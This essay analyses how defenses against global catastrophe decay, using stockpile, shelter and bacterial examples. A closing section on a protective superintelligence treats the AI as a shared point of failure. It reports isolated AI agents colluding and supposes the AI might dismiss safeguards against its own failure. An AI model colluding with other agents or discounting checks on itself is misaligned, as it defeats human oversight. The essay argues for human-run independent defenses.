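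A common objection is that the earlier layers are used far more often. With the figures above, prevention fails 1 time in 5, and the resilience layer is needed only 1 time in 50. Halving c would also halve the number of smaller catastrophes, which kill people without threatening the species, while halving e would save nobody unless a global catastrophe occurred. A government that cares about ordinary disasters as well as extinction should therefore prefer prevention to response, and response to resilience, when their costs are equal. The objection is sound, but it assumes a broader goal than avoiding extinction, and the formula for extinction still holds.

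For an unlisted hazard, the rule lets planners compare measures without estimating how likely the hazard is, because halving e halves p whatever c and g are. They still have to estimate how much a measure would reduce e, and a sealed shelter that halved e for a pandemic might do nothing against a hostile AI. Some kinds of prevention might also work against unlisted hazards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest regular searches for unknown risks and stricter safety norms in institutions that try new and possibly dangerous things.

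The formula also treats one hazard at a time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that hazards and layers affect one another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for instance, might slow research into a treatment. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway partly because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to theirs. The congestion kept planes from using the separate taxi routes that would normally have prevented the collision. Cremer and Kemp take this criticism further. They think it is naive to ask whether a single hazard, such as climate change, is an existential risk, and would ask how much it raises the overall chance of extinction given everything else wrong with the world. Their question is better, but much harder to answer with numbers.

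### Futures missing from the list

All of these methods need a list of futures, a model that generates them or a starting estimate. The loss table includes a column for the unlisted hazard, so it can show what happens when a planner leaves a hazard out.

Suppose the government had listed only hazard A and "no disaster." Targeted defense has the smallest loss in both futures, so the government would choose it whether it used expected value, maximin or minimax regret. It would then lose 90 if the unlisted hazard struck, even though the agreement among the three rules would look like strong evidence for targeted defense.

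Now suppose the government had also listed hazard B but still had not thought of the unlisted hazard. Maximin would choose general defense, with a worst loss of 45, and minimax regret would choose the mix, just as they did when the table included the unlisted hazard. The government would have bought some protection against a hazard it had never imagined, because that hazard and B do their damage in similar ways. For a government planning in 1960, for example, B might be a volcanic eruption that ruins harvests, and the unlisted hazard might be a nuclear winter.

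Robustness across listed futures is therefore evidence of robustness to an unlisted hazard, but only to the extent that the hazard causes harm through effects that some listed future already includes. A long list doesn't guarantee this. The 1,611 futures in the carbon tax study varied 30 inputs in every direction the data allowed, but a search over those inputs could not find a failure that depended on an input the study left out. Similarly, a thousand versions of an influenza pandemic would not have shown Britain's planners what a long lockdown would do to schools.

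A planner can improve the odds by choosing futures with varied effects rather than the most likely ones. Some can leave out the cause, such as five years without a harvest, a year without electricity, or a disease that nobody can treat. The planner can roughly check for gaps using the five ways a catastrophe could reach everyone. A margin beyond what the listed futures require, like Jebari's safety factors, helps against hazards that are worse than expected, but less against hazards of a different kind.

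Ben-Haim gives a reason to think some gaps in knowledge will always remain. People change their behavior when they learn new things, and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow. How a society will behave is therefore partly undetermined until the discoveries occur. The argument applies most strongly to hazards that people create.

Even the losses in the "unlisted hazard" column depend on guesses about how the hazard works. The figures of 90, 50 and 60 assume that general defense would help. If the hazard were instead an enemy who seized the stockpiles, the losses might be 70 for targeted defense, 95 for general defense and 85 for the mix. Targeted defense would then be the maximin choice, with a worst loss of 80, while the mix would still be the minimax regret choice, with a largest regret of 15. The mix does well under both guesses because its loss is never far above that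 of the best option, but it could easily do badly under a third.

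## Why unused defenses decay

Defenses against rare hazards deteriorate while they stand idle, which is most of the time, and the fixed values in the table of losses do not reflect this. The elastic straps on respirators perish, vaccines lose potency and diesel fuel goes bad. Skills can fade even faster. People who learn cardiopulmonary resuscitation usually lose much of the technique within a year unless they practice.

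A funded maintenance schedule can deal with both problems. Protecting a defense from the people who run it is harder, because they can weaken it while doing their jobs sensibly.

### How spare capacity disappears

A hospital that keeps 20 percent of its beds empty in case of an epidemic looks wasteful every ordinary winter. A manager who fills half of them treats more patients, saves money and sees no harm, and the next manager starts with only 10 percent of beds empty.

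The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gave a general account of how organizations drift toward accidents. An organization has to stay within financial, workload and safety limits. Managers cut costs to stay clear of the financial limit, and workers save effort to stay clear of the workload limit. Both pressures move the organization toward the safety limit, and people rarely notice how close they are until they cross it.

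Rasmussen expected layered defenses to "degenerate systematically through time" wherever cost pressure dominates, because backups hide one another's faults. His example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to decisions in separate departments and companies that led to overloaded trucks, excess passengers, time pressure and the crew's working patterns. Each decision saved a little money or time, and the people making it could not see the others.

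Rasmussen drew on disaster investigations, which cover only organizations that crossed the limit, so they can't show how many drift and then recover. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The pressures he described were built into the model, so the result shows that his account is consistent, but not that drift is common.

### When warnings come to seem normal

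How people interpret evidence of danger can shift in the same gradual way. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying the space shuttle after engineers found that hot gas was eroding the booster seals that later failed on Challenger. She concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct, and called the process behind it the "normalization of deviance."

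After each sign of damage, engineers and managers acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched again. They judged new damage against what they had last accepted instead of the original standard. If each of 24 reviews had accepted damage just 10 percent worse than the one before, the limit would have risen almost tenfold without anyone deciding to raise it by that much.

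According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty, and NASA came to regard the seals as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. Some engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's last launch but did not have enough data to persuade managers. Investigators found the same pattern after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. *System Effects* explains that some part had problems on every mission, so neither the eroded seals nor the foam that broke off the fuel tank seemed like a sign of danger.

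Early-warning systems are vulnerable to this problem because most of their alarms are false. The sewage network in the earlier example would produce about 100 false alarms for each real pandemic. Staff who had correctly dismissed 99 of them would have good reason to expect the next to be false. A written standard for which alarms require action would at least make any loosening visible, provided staff could not change it while reviewing an alarm.

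### Why a careful planner also cuts

A planner who avoids all these errors may still cut the budget, because quiet years are evidence that a hazard is rare. Suppose the planner begins by expecting one disaster every 50 years and gives this estimate the same weight as 50 years of records containing one disaster. After T more years without a disaster, the standard Bayesian estimate of the yearly rate is

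1 / (50 + T)

The chance of at least one disaster in the next ten years, averaged over all the rates the planner still considers possible, is 10 / (60 + T).

| Quiet years | Estimated rate | Chance of a disaster in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 50 years | 17 percent |
| 50 | 1 in 100 years | 9 percent |
| 150 | 1 in 200 years | 5 percent |

The estimated rate falls by half after 50 quiet years and to a quarter after 150, whether or not the true rate has changed. If the true rate stays at 1 in 50 per year, the chance of 50 quiet years is about 37 percent, and the chance of 150 is about 5 percent. Under the square-root rule for dividing a budget, the hazard's weight would fall by 29 percent after 50 quiet years and by half after 150.

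The planner also raises the estimate and spending only after a disaster, too late to protect people from it. If a disaster strikes at the end of the 50th year, the estimate goes from 1 in 100 back to 1 in 50.

This reasoning is correct for a hazard with a steady rate, such as large earthquakes. Like Ord's argument about asteroids, it does not work for hazards that new technology is making more likely. A surviving society's record is also weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

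General-purpose defenses have an advantage here because they are used more often. If a reserve helps against five independent hazards that each strike once in 50 years, people will need it about once a decade, and the chance of 50 years without any use is under 1 percent. Its supporters can point to recent cases when it helped. A sealed refuge that matters only in the worst catastrophe has no such record, so it is probably the easiest to cut.

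### The masks that nobody replaced

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US government distributed 85 million N95 respirators from its Strategic National Stockpile. Manufacturers urged it to restock immediately, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Officials instead spent most of their annual budget of about $600 million on lifesaving drugs and equipment, The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020) reported.

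*The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) describes the pressures on the US stockpile of emergency medical supplies. The stockpile's budget authority fell overall between 2010 and 2017, while Congress kept adding duties. Officials gave priority to products they could not buy on the open market, such as antidotes to nerve agents, and expected to be able to buy masks when needed. Hospitals, states and manufacturers also kept little in reserve. Each choice was defensible alone, but they all relied on the same factories, many of them abroad, so a single disruption could leave them all short at once, which is a common-cause failure.

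When Covid-19 arrived, the American stockpile sent out about 12 million N95 respirators and 30 million other masks. *At the Epicenter of COVID-19* estimates that this was about 1 percent of what the country needed. It also reports that Australia's reserve had fallen from 40 million masks in 2009 to 12 million in January 2020. The American distribution system was in better condition than the stock, as the auditors found that staff followed their procedures well and shipped about 90 percent of the relevant goods in two weeks.

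France lost more. *Santé publique* (Sénat, 2020), the report of a Senate inquiry, found that the state's stock of FFP2 respirators, the European equivalent of N95s, fell from 700 million in 2011 to 700,000 in 2016. Its stock of surgical masks fell from 754 million at the end of 2017 to 100 million two years later. The state had bought most of the surgical masks between 2003 and 2005, and in 2018 about 610 million of them failed tests against a newer quality standard. The director general of health ordered 50 million replacements, and another 50 million if the budget allowed. He did not tell the minister that the stock would stay so small.

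By the end of 2019, the state had destroyed about 200 million of the old masks. When the health minister defended this in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy called out that they had been better than nothing. The deputy had a point, because judging the masks by a standard meant for hospital staff in ordinary times left the public with none in an emergency.

The inquiry estimated that rebuilding the stock to a billion surgical masks in October 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the crisis. Leaving aside storage costs and lives, the purchase was worthwhile if the chance of needing the masks before they expired was above 27/450, or 6 percent. If masks last ten years, the planner using the estimates in the table would buy them after 50 quiet years but not after 150.

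France had gone only nine years since its last pandemic. Starting from the same prior estimate in 2009, the planner would still have put the chance of another within ten years at about 14 percent, so the quiet years cannot justify the French decision, even on price alone. A better explanation is that nobody with authority over the budget had to defend the size of the stock. Representatives of the public health agency also told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale that it had lost 20 percent of its staff.

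### Shelters that closed and stocks that lasted

The American fallout shelters of the Cold War decayed more completely. From 1961, the federal government surveyed existing buildings for space that could protect people from radioactive dust, marked suitable buildings with yellow and black signs, and stocked many with crackers, water drums and medical kits. It stopped buying food for the shelters within a few years, and by the 1970s many of the crackers were rancid.

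In some places people forgot the fallout shelter supplies. In 2006, workers inspecting the Brooklyn Bridge found a sealed room containing an estimated 352,000 crackers, along with blankets and medicine. Shelter signs stayed up for decades after the program ended, directing people to shelters that no longer had supplies.

Switzerland kept its shelters. The main difference was that a law from the 1960s required anyone putting up a new building to include a shelter or pay a fee toward public ones, so the system grew without a new decision each year. Owners may use the rooms as wine cellars or storage if they can clear them within days. Even so, the lower house of parliament voted to abolish the requirement in March 2011, days before the accident at Fukushima. Parliament then kept it, mainly for larger buildings.

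Finland pays for its emergency stocks through a levy on energy, which goes into a fund outside the ordinary state budget. The National Emergency Supply Agency holds fuel, medical supplies and enough grain for at least six months. In March 2020, it sent hospitals old but still usable masks from its stores. It also bought more masks, but a shipment from China failed hospital standards, and the agency's head resigned.

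These comparisons cover only a few countries, and the Swiss and Finns may simply have worried more about war than Americans did after the 1960s. But in both countries, funding continued each year unless someone acted to stop it.

Several governments have recently begun to restore what they gave up after the Cold War. Norway closed its grain stores in 2003 and has contracted with private companies to rebuild them, aiming for three months' supply by the end of the decade. In July 2025, the European Commission published its first strategy for stockpiling essential goods. Germany gave up on public shelters in 2007, and in June 2025 the head of its civil protection office said the remaining ones could hold about 480,000 people, roughly half a percent of the population. He proposed adapting tunnels, subway stations and parking garages to quickly make room for a million people. At the start of 2026,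 the Swiss government raised the fee for builders who leave out a shelter.

These decisions followed Covid-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as one would expect of governments that revise their estimates after each shock. The new stocks may still not last. The United States created a reserve of drug ingredients in 2020, but it was nearly empty in August 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to fill it.

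### Ten refuges over a century

A refuge has to survive every budget between its construction and the catastrophe. If a refuge closes with a probability of 3 percent a year, the chance that it is still open after a century is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. With ten refuges that close independently of one another, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 39 percent

If one budget decision governs all ten, they close together, and the chance goes back to about 5 percent.

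| Chance of closing each year | One refuge lasts a century | At least one of ten, separate decisions | At least one of ten, one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.6 percent | 6 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 3 percent | 5 percent | 39 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 percent | 37 percent | 99 percent | 37 percent |

Real cases would fall between the last two columns. If a shared decision accounts for 1 of the 3 percentage points, the chance that at least one survives is about 28 percent.

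Lowering the closure rate can do more than building additional refuges. At a closure rate of 3 percent a year, a planner needs 48 independent refuges for a 90 percent chance that at least one lasts the century, but at 1 percent the planner needs only six. These figures pessimistically assume that nobody reopens a closed refuge or founds a new one. They also assume that every open refuge works, which is optimistic because an underfunded one may stay open long after its food has expired.

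### What bacteria lose in easy conditions

Living things also lose defenses they stop needing. When the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* runs short of food, some of its cells turn into spores, which are dormant and can survive heat, radiation and long starvation. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* (Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon, 2026) estimates that forming a spore and reviving it takes roughly 10 percent of a cell's energy budget. Major groups of bacteria descended from spore-formers have lost the ability.

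Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, observed the early stages of such a decline. They kept four cultures in broth and moved a thousandth of each into fresh broth every 56 hours, 11 times, for about 110 generations. The cells starved only briefly in each round, so becoming a spore gave a cell little protection and made it slower to resume growing.

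By the fourth transfer, the cultures were making fewer spores, and the number kept falling. By the end, the cells started growing almost immediately after a transfer, while their ancestors had taken about two hours, and they reached a peak density 3.6 times that of their ancestors. Sagarin and colleagues sequenced five strains that had become poor at making spores. All five had mutations in the chain of signals that starts spore formation, four of them in the same gene.

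A minority of cells in the cultures still made spores, and made them faster than their ancestors had, although sequencing found no genetic change. Cultures seem to lose this defense completely only under easier conditions, such as a constant supply of food.

Two processes can destroy an unused trait. Mutations that damage it may accumulate because selection no longer removes the cells that carry them, or cells without the trait may outgrow the rest because they save energy. Maughan, Masel and colleagues (2007), in *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation*, found that the first process alone could explain the loss in four of five laboratory populations. Karakoç and colleagues think selection also favors losing the ability to make spores because making them takes energy. Similarly, a refuge that people maintain but never use can deteriorate or lose its funding.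 Making it cheaper to run would protect it from budget cuts, but it would still deteriorate unless somebody inspected it.

### Ways to keep a defense ready

Unlike bacteria, people can decide to keep a defense they are not using. The simplest method is rotation, which means using the oldest stock in daily life and replacing it. This works well for grain, since a country that stores six months' supply can eat through it twice a year. But a rotating reserve can be no larger than yearly use multiplied by shelf life. If hospitals normally use 100 million masks a year and masks last five years, the limit is 500 million. Rotation can do almost nothing for nerve-agent antidotes, which nobody uses in a normal year. It can also serve as an excuse. French officials blamed their small stock of masks on a switch to rotation, but the Senate inquiry pointed out that rotation does not explain why the stock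 shrank.

Drills reveal faults that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose an emergency generator develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. If its owner tests it every month and repairs any faults, it will be out of order about 0.4 percent of the time. With a yearly test, the figure is about 5 percent, and if nobody tests it for ten years, there is a 63 percent chance that it is broken by then. But a drill is useful only if somebody acts on the results. In August 2019, American agencies rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion and found that the country could not make or import enough protective equipment. Official reviewers had already identified this weakness after the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The report on the exercise came out in January 2020, too late to fix the problem before the COVID-19 pandemic.

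Legal duties have a mixed record. US law required the health department to review the stockpile every year, but the expert group responsible did not meet from 2018 to 2020. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) found that the department had completed no reviews for fiscal years 2020 through 2022. In France, a 2013 policy left employers to decide whether to stock masks for their workers, and the state never checked whether they did. The Swiss duty has held up better, perhaps because officials can refuse building permission to anyone who doesn't comply.

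Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns work only as long as they keep pushing against the pressure to save money, which may explain why a single law or campaign is not enough. He had more hope for showing people how close they were to the limits. For a stockpile, that might mean publishing each month how many days of an epidemic it would cover.

An endowment, a fund whose investment income pays the running costs, removes the yearly budget decision. Hanson's $2 million shelter for 36 people would last four years, so replacing it continually would cost about $500,000 a year. A fund earning 3 percent above inflation would need about $17 million to cover this indefinitely. In 2018 the Crop Trust, which supports gene banks, agreed to pay the International Rice Research Institute $1.4 million a year permanently, though it is too early to judge whether the payments will last. However, a government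 can seize all the endowments in its territory. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses in England and Wales, many of which had been funded by their own property for centuries.

Automated upkeep removes some of the need for human attention. Many emergency generators start themselves for regular tests. The Svalbard seed vault relies partly on permafrost, which would keep the seeds frozen for some time if the cooling failed. But in 2016 meltwater ran into its entrance tunnel, and although the seeds were unharmed, people had to rebuild the tunnel. Nobody has shown that a machine can maintain a complex site for decades without help. An AI system that looked after every refuge would also be another shared point of failure.

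Dual use, in which a defense also does an everyday job, probably has the best record of keeping defenses in working order. Swiss families who use their shelters as cellars have a reason to keep them dry, and a factory that makes ordinary vaccines keeps staff who could make a new one. But everyday use ties the reserve to the system it is supposed to back up. A spare ward that treats ordinary patients may already be full when an epidemic begins, and a refuge that doubles as a hotel admits guests who may already be infected.

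Suppose an idle backup has decayed so badly that it fails 1 time in 10 when the main system goes down. A backup in daily use fails on its own only 1 time in 50, but half the events that disable the main system also disable this backup. It would fail in about 51 percent of emergencies, about five times as often as the idle one. If only 5 percent of those events disabled both systems, the backup in daily use would fail about 7 percent of the time and be the better choice.

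A planner can combine defenses in regular use with defenses held in reserve, to avoid depending on either kind alone. Most of a country's emergency grain could sit in commercial silos, where millers would keep it fresh. A smaller store could stay out of trade in another region, with its own fuel, staff and funding. Somebody would have to check that grain every year and throw some of it away, and the store's funders would have to accept the waste as part of the cost.

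## What a protective superintelligence should favor

Someone has to inspect an emergency grain store every year and pay for the grain that spoils. A protective superintelligence could do this for thousands of stores without waiting for a budget vote, which would remove one of the main reasons defenses decay. No such system exists, so any claim about what it should favor rests on assumptions that nobody can test. The assumptions here are that the system is far more capable than people, shares their goals, and still cannot foresee every hazard.

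### The risk that foresight leaves behind

The case for resilience rests on the risk that remains after prediction. Suppose that modeled hazards make up 9 parts of the total risk and unmodeled hazards make up 1 part. If the superintelligence's foresight removes 99 percent of the modeled risk, 0.09 parts of it remain, and unmodeled hazards make up 1/1.09, or about 92 percent, of the new total. Removing the rest of the modeled risk would gain only 0.09 parts, so a general-purpose measure would do better if it removed more than 9 percent of the unmodeled risk.

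The switch to resilience could come well before that point. Suppose 9 of 10 parts of the risk are modeled, each unit of effort on prediction cuts the modeled risk to a tenth, and each unit on resilience halves all the risk, modeled or not. The first unit should go to prediction, which lowers the total from 10 parts to 1.9, while resilience would lower it only to 5. The second should go to resilience, which lowers the total to 0.95, while more prediction would lower it only to 1.09.

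The 9 to 1 split is only an illustration, but the argument holds under fairly large changes to it. The risks Ord lists add up to about 15.6 percent over the next century, and he puts unforeseen ones at about 3.3 percent. If the system removed 99 percent of the listed risk, unforeseen hazards would make up about 96 percent of the remainder. Even at Pamlin and Armstrong's much lower estimate of 0.1 percent, unforeseen hazards would make up about 39 percent.

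Cheap automated labor would strengthen the case for refuges and reserves, because most of the work they require is digging, building, stocking and inspecting. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt advise people who work on existential risks to plan for a world with abundant cognition and prepare to help with automation. If automation cut the running cost of Hanson's 36-person shelter to a tenth, the endowment needed to cover that cost indefinitely would fall from about $17 million to $1.7 million.

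Cheap machine labor would not reduce the need for 15,000 people a year to live underground in a hundred of Jebari's staffed shelters. It would also help anyone trying to build a weapon.

### What better foresight could still find

A superintelligence would presumably shrink the unmodeled part, which the leftover-risk argument holds fixed, by discovering some of those hazards and removing most of their risk. If it discovered half of them, the total would fall from 1.09 parts to about 0.6. A resilience program that stopped half of all the remaining catastrophes would do slightly better, bringing the total to about 0.55. Doing both would bring it to about 0.3, since resilience also works against hazards that remain undiscovered.

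Better foresight would also change which kinds of hazard remain unforeseen. A superintelligence would be much less likely than the planners of 1960 to overlook a new route to a familiar harm, such as nuclear winter. The hazards it missed might be mostly strange ones that grain, masks and hospital beds do nothing about. If so, resilience would become less effective just as the leftover-risk argument made it look more important. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be, but it seems to me the most serious weakness in that argument.

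Resilience is also weak against hazards that are everywhere at once and, as Baum argues, against vastly more powerful adversaries. Even a refuge that works may save only the people inside it. A system charged with the survival of the species might accept that as a last resort, but one charged with protecting the people now alive would put much more into stopping the catastrophe.

### What AI forecasting can do at the end of 2026

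The argument for prediction depends on how much an AI could discover, and existing systems give some evidence about that. They are now very good at forecasting events that somebody has specified. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so newer models were compared with human scores that had not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

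Contests with live human competitors show similar results. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so adding more bots did not make up for including weaker ones.

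Forecasts have become cheap. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide AI prediction system, puts the cost of one good forecast at about a dollar. At that price, a defender with a list of 1,000 technologies could check whether each pair might be dangerous in combination for about $500,000, and check every group of three for about $166 million. If 1 answer in 1,000 were a false alarm, the pairs alone would produce about 500 false alarms to investigate.

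But forecasters in these contests answer questions that someone has already written. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, a good question has an objective answer by a set date and a source that settles it. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and existing databases. In 1960, a panel could have correctly answered every question it was given about nuclear war without ever being asked about smoke.

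A defender would also need conditional forecasts, which remain unproven. To choose between air filters and a larger grain reserve, the defender has to know how many people would die with each. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems have probably improved since.

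Even a good conditional forecast may not identify a cause. Cities that buy air filters might have fewer deaths because they are richer. Researchers at the institute are studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

Forecasters have done particularly badly on AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. The experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the usual method of starting from how often something happened in the past may work worse in this field. This matters because most unforeseen hazards are likely to come from new technology,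 where the past is a poor guide.

Researchers could test discovery more directly. Developers already test forecasting systems on past events using snapshots of old data. Researchers could similarly train a system only on documents written before 1960, ask it how a nuclear war might kill people far from the bombs, and check whether its answers included smoke. Success would be evidence that AI can turn unmodeled hazards into modeled ones, though the test would cover only hazards that people have since discovered.

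### When the protector is the shared cause

Every defense that a superintelligence ran would depend on it. In the earlier example, a hazard gets past prevention 1 time in 5, response 1 time in 10 and resilience 1 time in 20, which gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. If the superintelligence took over all three layers and made each fail a tenth as often, the chance of extinction would fall to 1 in a million, provided the layers' failures were unrelated.

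Suppose the system itself fails 1 time in 1,000, because of a flaw in its goals, a successful attack or a gap in its understanding, and all three layers fail with it. The chance of extinction then returns to about 1 in 1,000. In the beta-factor model's terms, the defender is a shared cause of failure.

If people instead kept control of the resilience layer, at its old failure rate of 1 in 20, the chance of extinction would be about 6 in 100,000. That is about 17 times lower than if the system ran everything, even though the human-run layer is ten times less reliable than the system's version. Handing over the resilience layer would be better only if the system failed less than about once in 100,000 times.

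| Who runs the layers | The system works | The system fails (1 in 1,000) | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The system runs all three** | 1 in a million | Certain extinction | About 100 in 100,000 |
| **People run resilience** | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | About 6 in 100,000 |

Running many copies would not solve this, because they would probably share the same goals and blind spots. A planner also cannot assume that the copies will stay separate. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had acted together.

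Some defenses therefore have to work without the superintelligence. Refuge residents should be able to open the door by hand, farmers should know how to grow food without its advice, and doctors should be able to report an unusual illness through other people. People would quickly lose these abilities if the superintelligence did everything well, so towns would have to practice, perhaps by running their water and food supplies without it for a week each year.

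The protector might judge defenses against its own failure a waste if it calculated that such a failure was very unlikely, and any flaw in the system could also affect that calculation. People would do better to set the share for these independent defenses in advance, much as Munthe would set a budget for precaution.

### Control or decentralized defense

A superintelligence that relied on prevention might have to watch and restrain people, because many of the worst hazards could come from their inventions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He suggests that some level of technology may make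 devastation almost certain unless the world polices individuals and governments far more effectively than it does now. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Partial measures would help little against such a weapon. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or 100,000. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, halving the number of willing people removes the danger only when the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. That interval covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or 6 percent of the five between one and 100,000.

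Bostrom considers nearly complete surveillance. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings, and officers would intervene if someone began preparing an act of mass destruction. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of the world's output. He also considers a global authority able to restrain governments. A protective superintelligence could presumably both run the surveillance and restrain governments.

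Surveillance would be an unusually general kind of prevention, since it could stop a deliberate attack whatever the weapon. But the watchers would still have to recognize the dangerous act, and Bostrom acknowledges that this depends on whether it looks different from things people want to allow. Surveillance would also do little about an accident nobody foresaw.

Total control could do harm as permanent as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Bostrom writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and push people toward bland conformity, and that a world government would be a "single point of failure." A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Cremer and Kemp call the danger that protective measures will do net harm "response risk." Suppose a civilization faced a 5 percent chance of ruin and total control cut that to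 1 percent. If permanent tyranny also counts as ruin, control would be worthwhile only if it added less than a 4 percent chance of permanent tyranny.

Waiting for a clear danger before building the surveillance system could leave too little time, because building it would take years and the warning might come only days ahead. Bostrom discusses preparing the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism." He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before it is used. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

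In *d/acc* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues for a different approach, which he calls decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because air filters slow the virus, pocket devices detect it in the air, and enough people put on masks or stay home. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss a similar idea, "sanctuary technology," which provides safety without taking away people's freedom.

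Buterin objects to central control mainly because the center is often a source of risk. He points out that government-funded research may have caused Covid-19 and that the WHO was slow to accept that the disease spreads through the air. The origin of the virus is still disputed, but the WHO example shows how one authority's mistake can affect responses everywhere.

Forethought's work on AI suggests ways to get some of the benefits of control without a controller. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss tools for anticipating problems and for coordination, such as automated negotiation that could help countries and AI companies find alternatives to racing. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposes giving many different people a more accurate picture of their situation. If many groups had good foresight, a gap in one group's model would be less likely to leave everyone exposed,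 as long as they did not all use the same AI.

The disagreement between Bostrom and Buterin depends largely on whether defense can be made easier than attack. Buterin accepts that decentralized societies do badly when it cannot. Bostrom favors speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, but thinks this will not be enough if attack keeps the advantage even after technology matures. For example, air filters work well against an airborne virus but would not protect a city from the homemade bomb Bostrom imagines.

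### Slowing down, and what it costs to learn less

Bostrom and Buterin would both slow some technologies. Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe, but that people should avoid work such as research into easier ways to enrich uranium. Buterin warns that delay does enormous harm and that whoever cheats will get ahead. If liability law proved too weak to control dangerous AI, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

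One version of this would require industrial AI hardware to receive a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, and every machine would stop if any signature were missing. This defense would work without the protective superintelligence and could stop it if it went wrong, but could also shut it down when people needed it. If each body independently missed a signature 1 week in 100, the chance of at least one unplanned shutdown in a year would be about 79 percent.

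Slowing a technology helps only if people use the extra time. If each invention carries a certain risk, inventing at half the speed spreads the same total risk over twice as many years. The total falls if better filters, laws or refuges are ready before the dangerous invention arrives. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. That ratio is a guess, but it seems right that urgent work achieves more per year.

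Wildavsky objected to such restrictions on the grounds that people who stop experimenting also stop learning. A superintelligence could recover some of that learning by experimenting in simulation, but a simulation depends on its makers' assumptions. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. A simulation with the same assumption would have repeated the error. The test revealed it, but also spread fallout over inhabited islands. Small, isolated experiments are therefore still valuable, except where even a small one could be terminal.

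### A verdict for each kind of hazard

The best mix of resilience and prediction depends on what a hazard does and how much warning it gives. A hazard may be of more than one kind, as when a hostile group releases a fast-spreading virus.

| Kind of hazard | What to favor | Premise behind the verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | Prediction | People can measure the hazard and know a remedy | Forecasts that nobody acts on |
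| **Familiar in its effects** | Resilience | Different causes do the same harm | Foresight that leaves only strange harms |
| **Fast** | Defenses already in operation | Damage comes before any response | Reliable early warning |
| **Ubiquitous** | Prevention | Nowhere on Earth is outside it | Shelters that keep it out |
| **Hostile** | Prevention and independent defenses | The opponent adapts | An opponent too weak to find or defeat the defenses |

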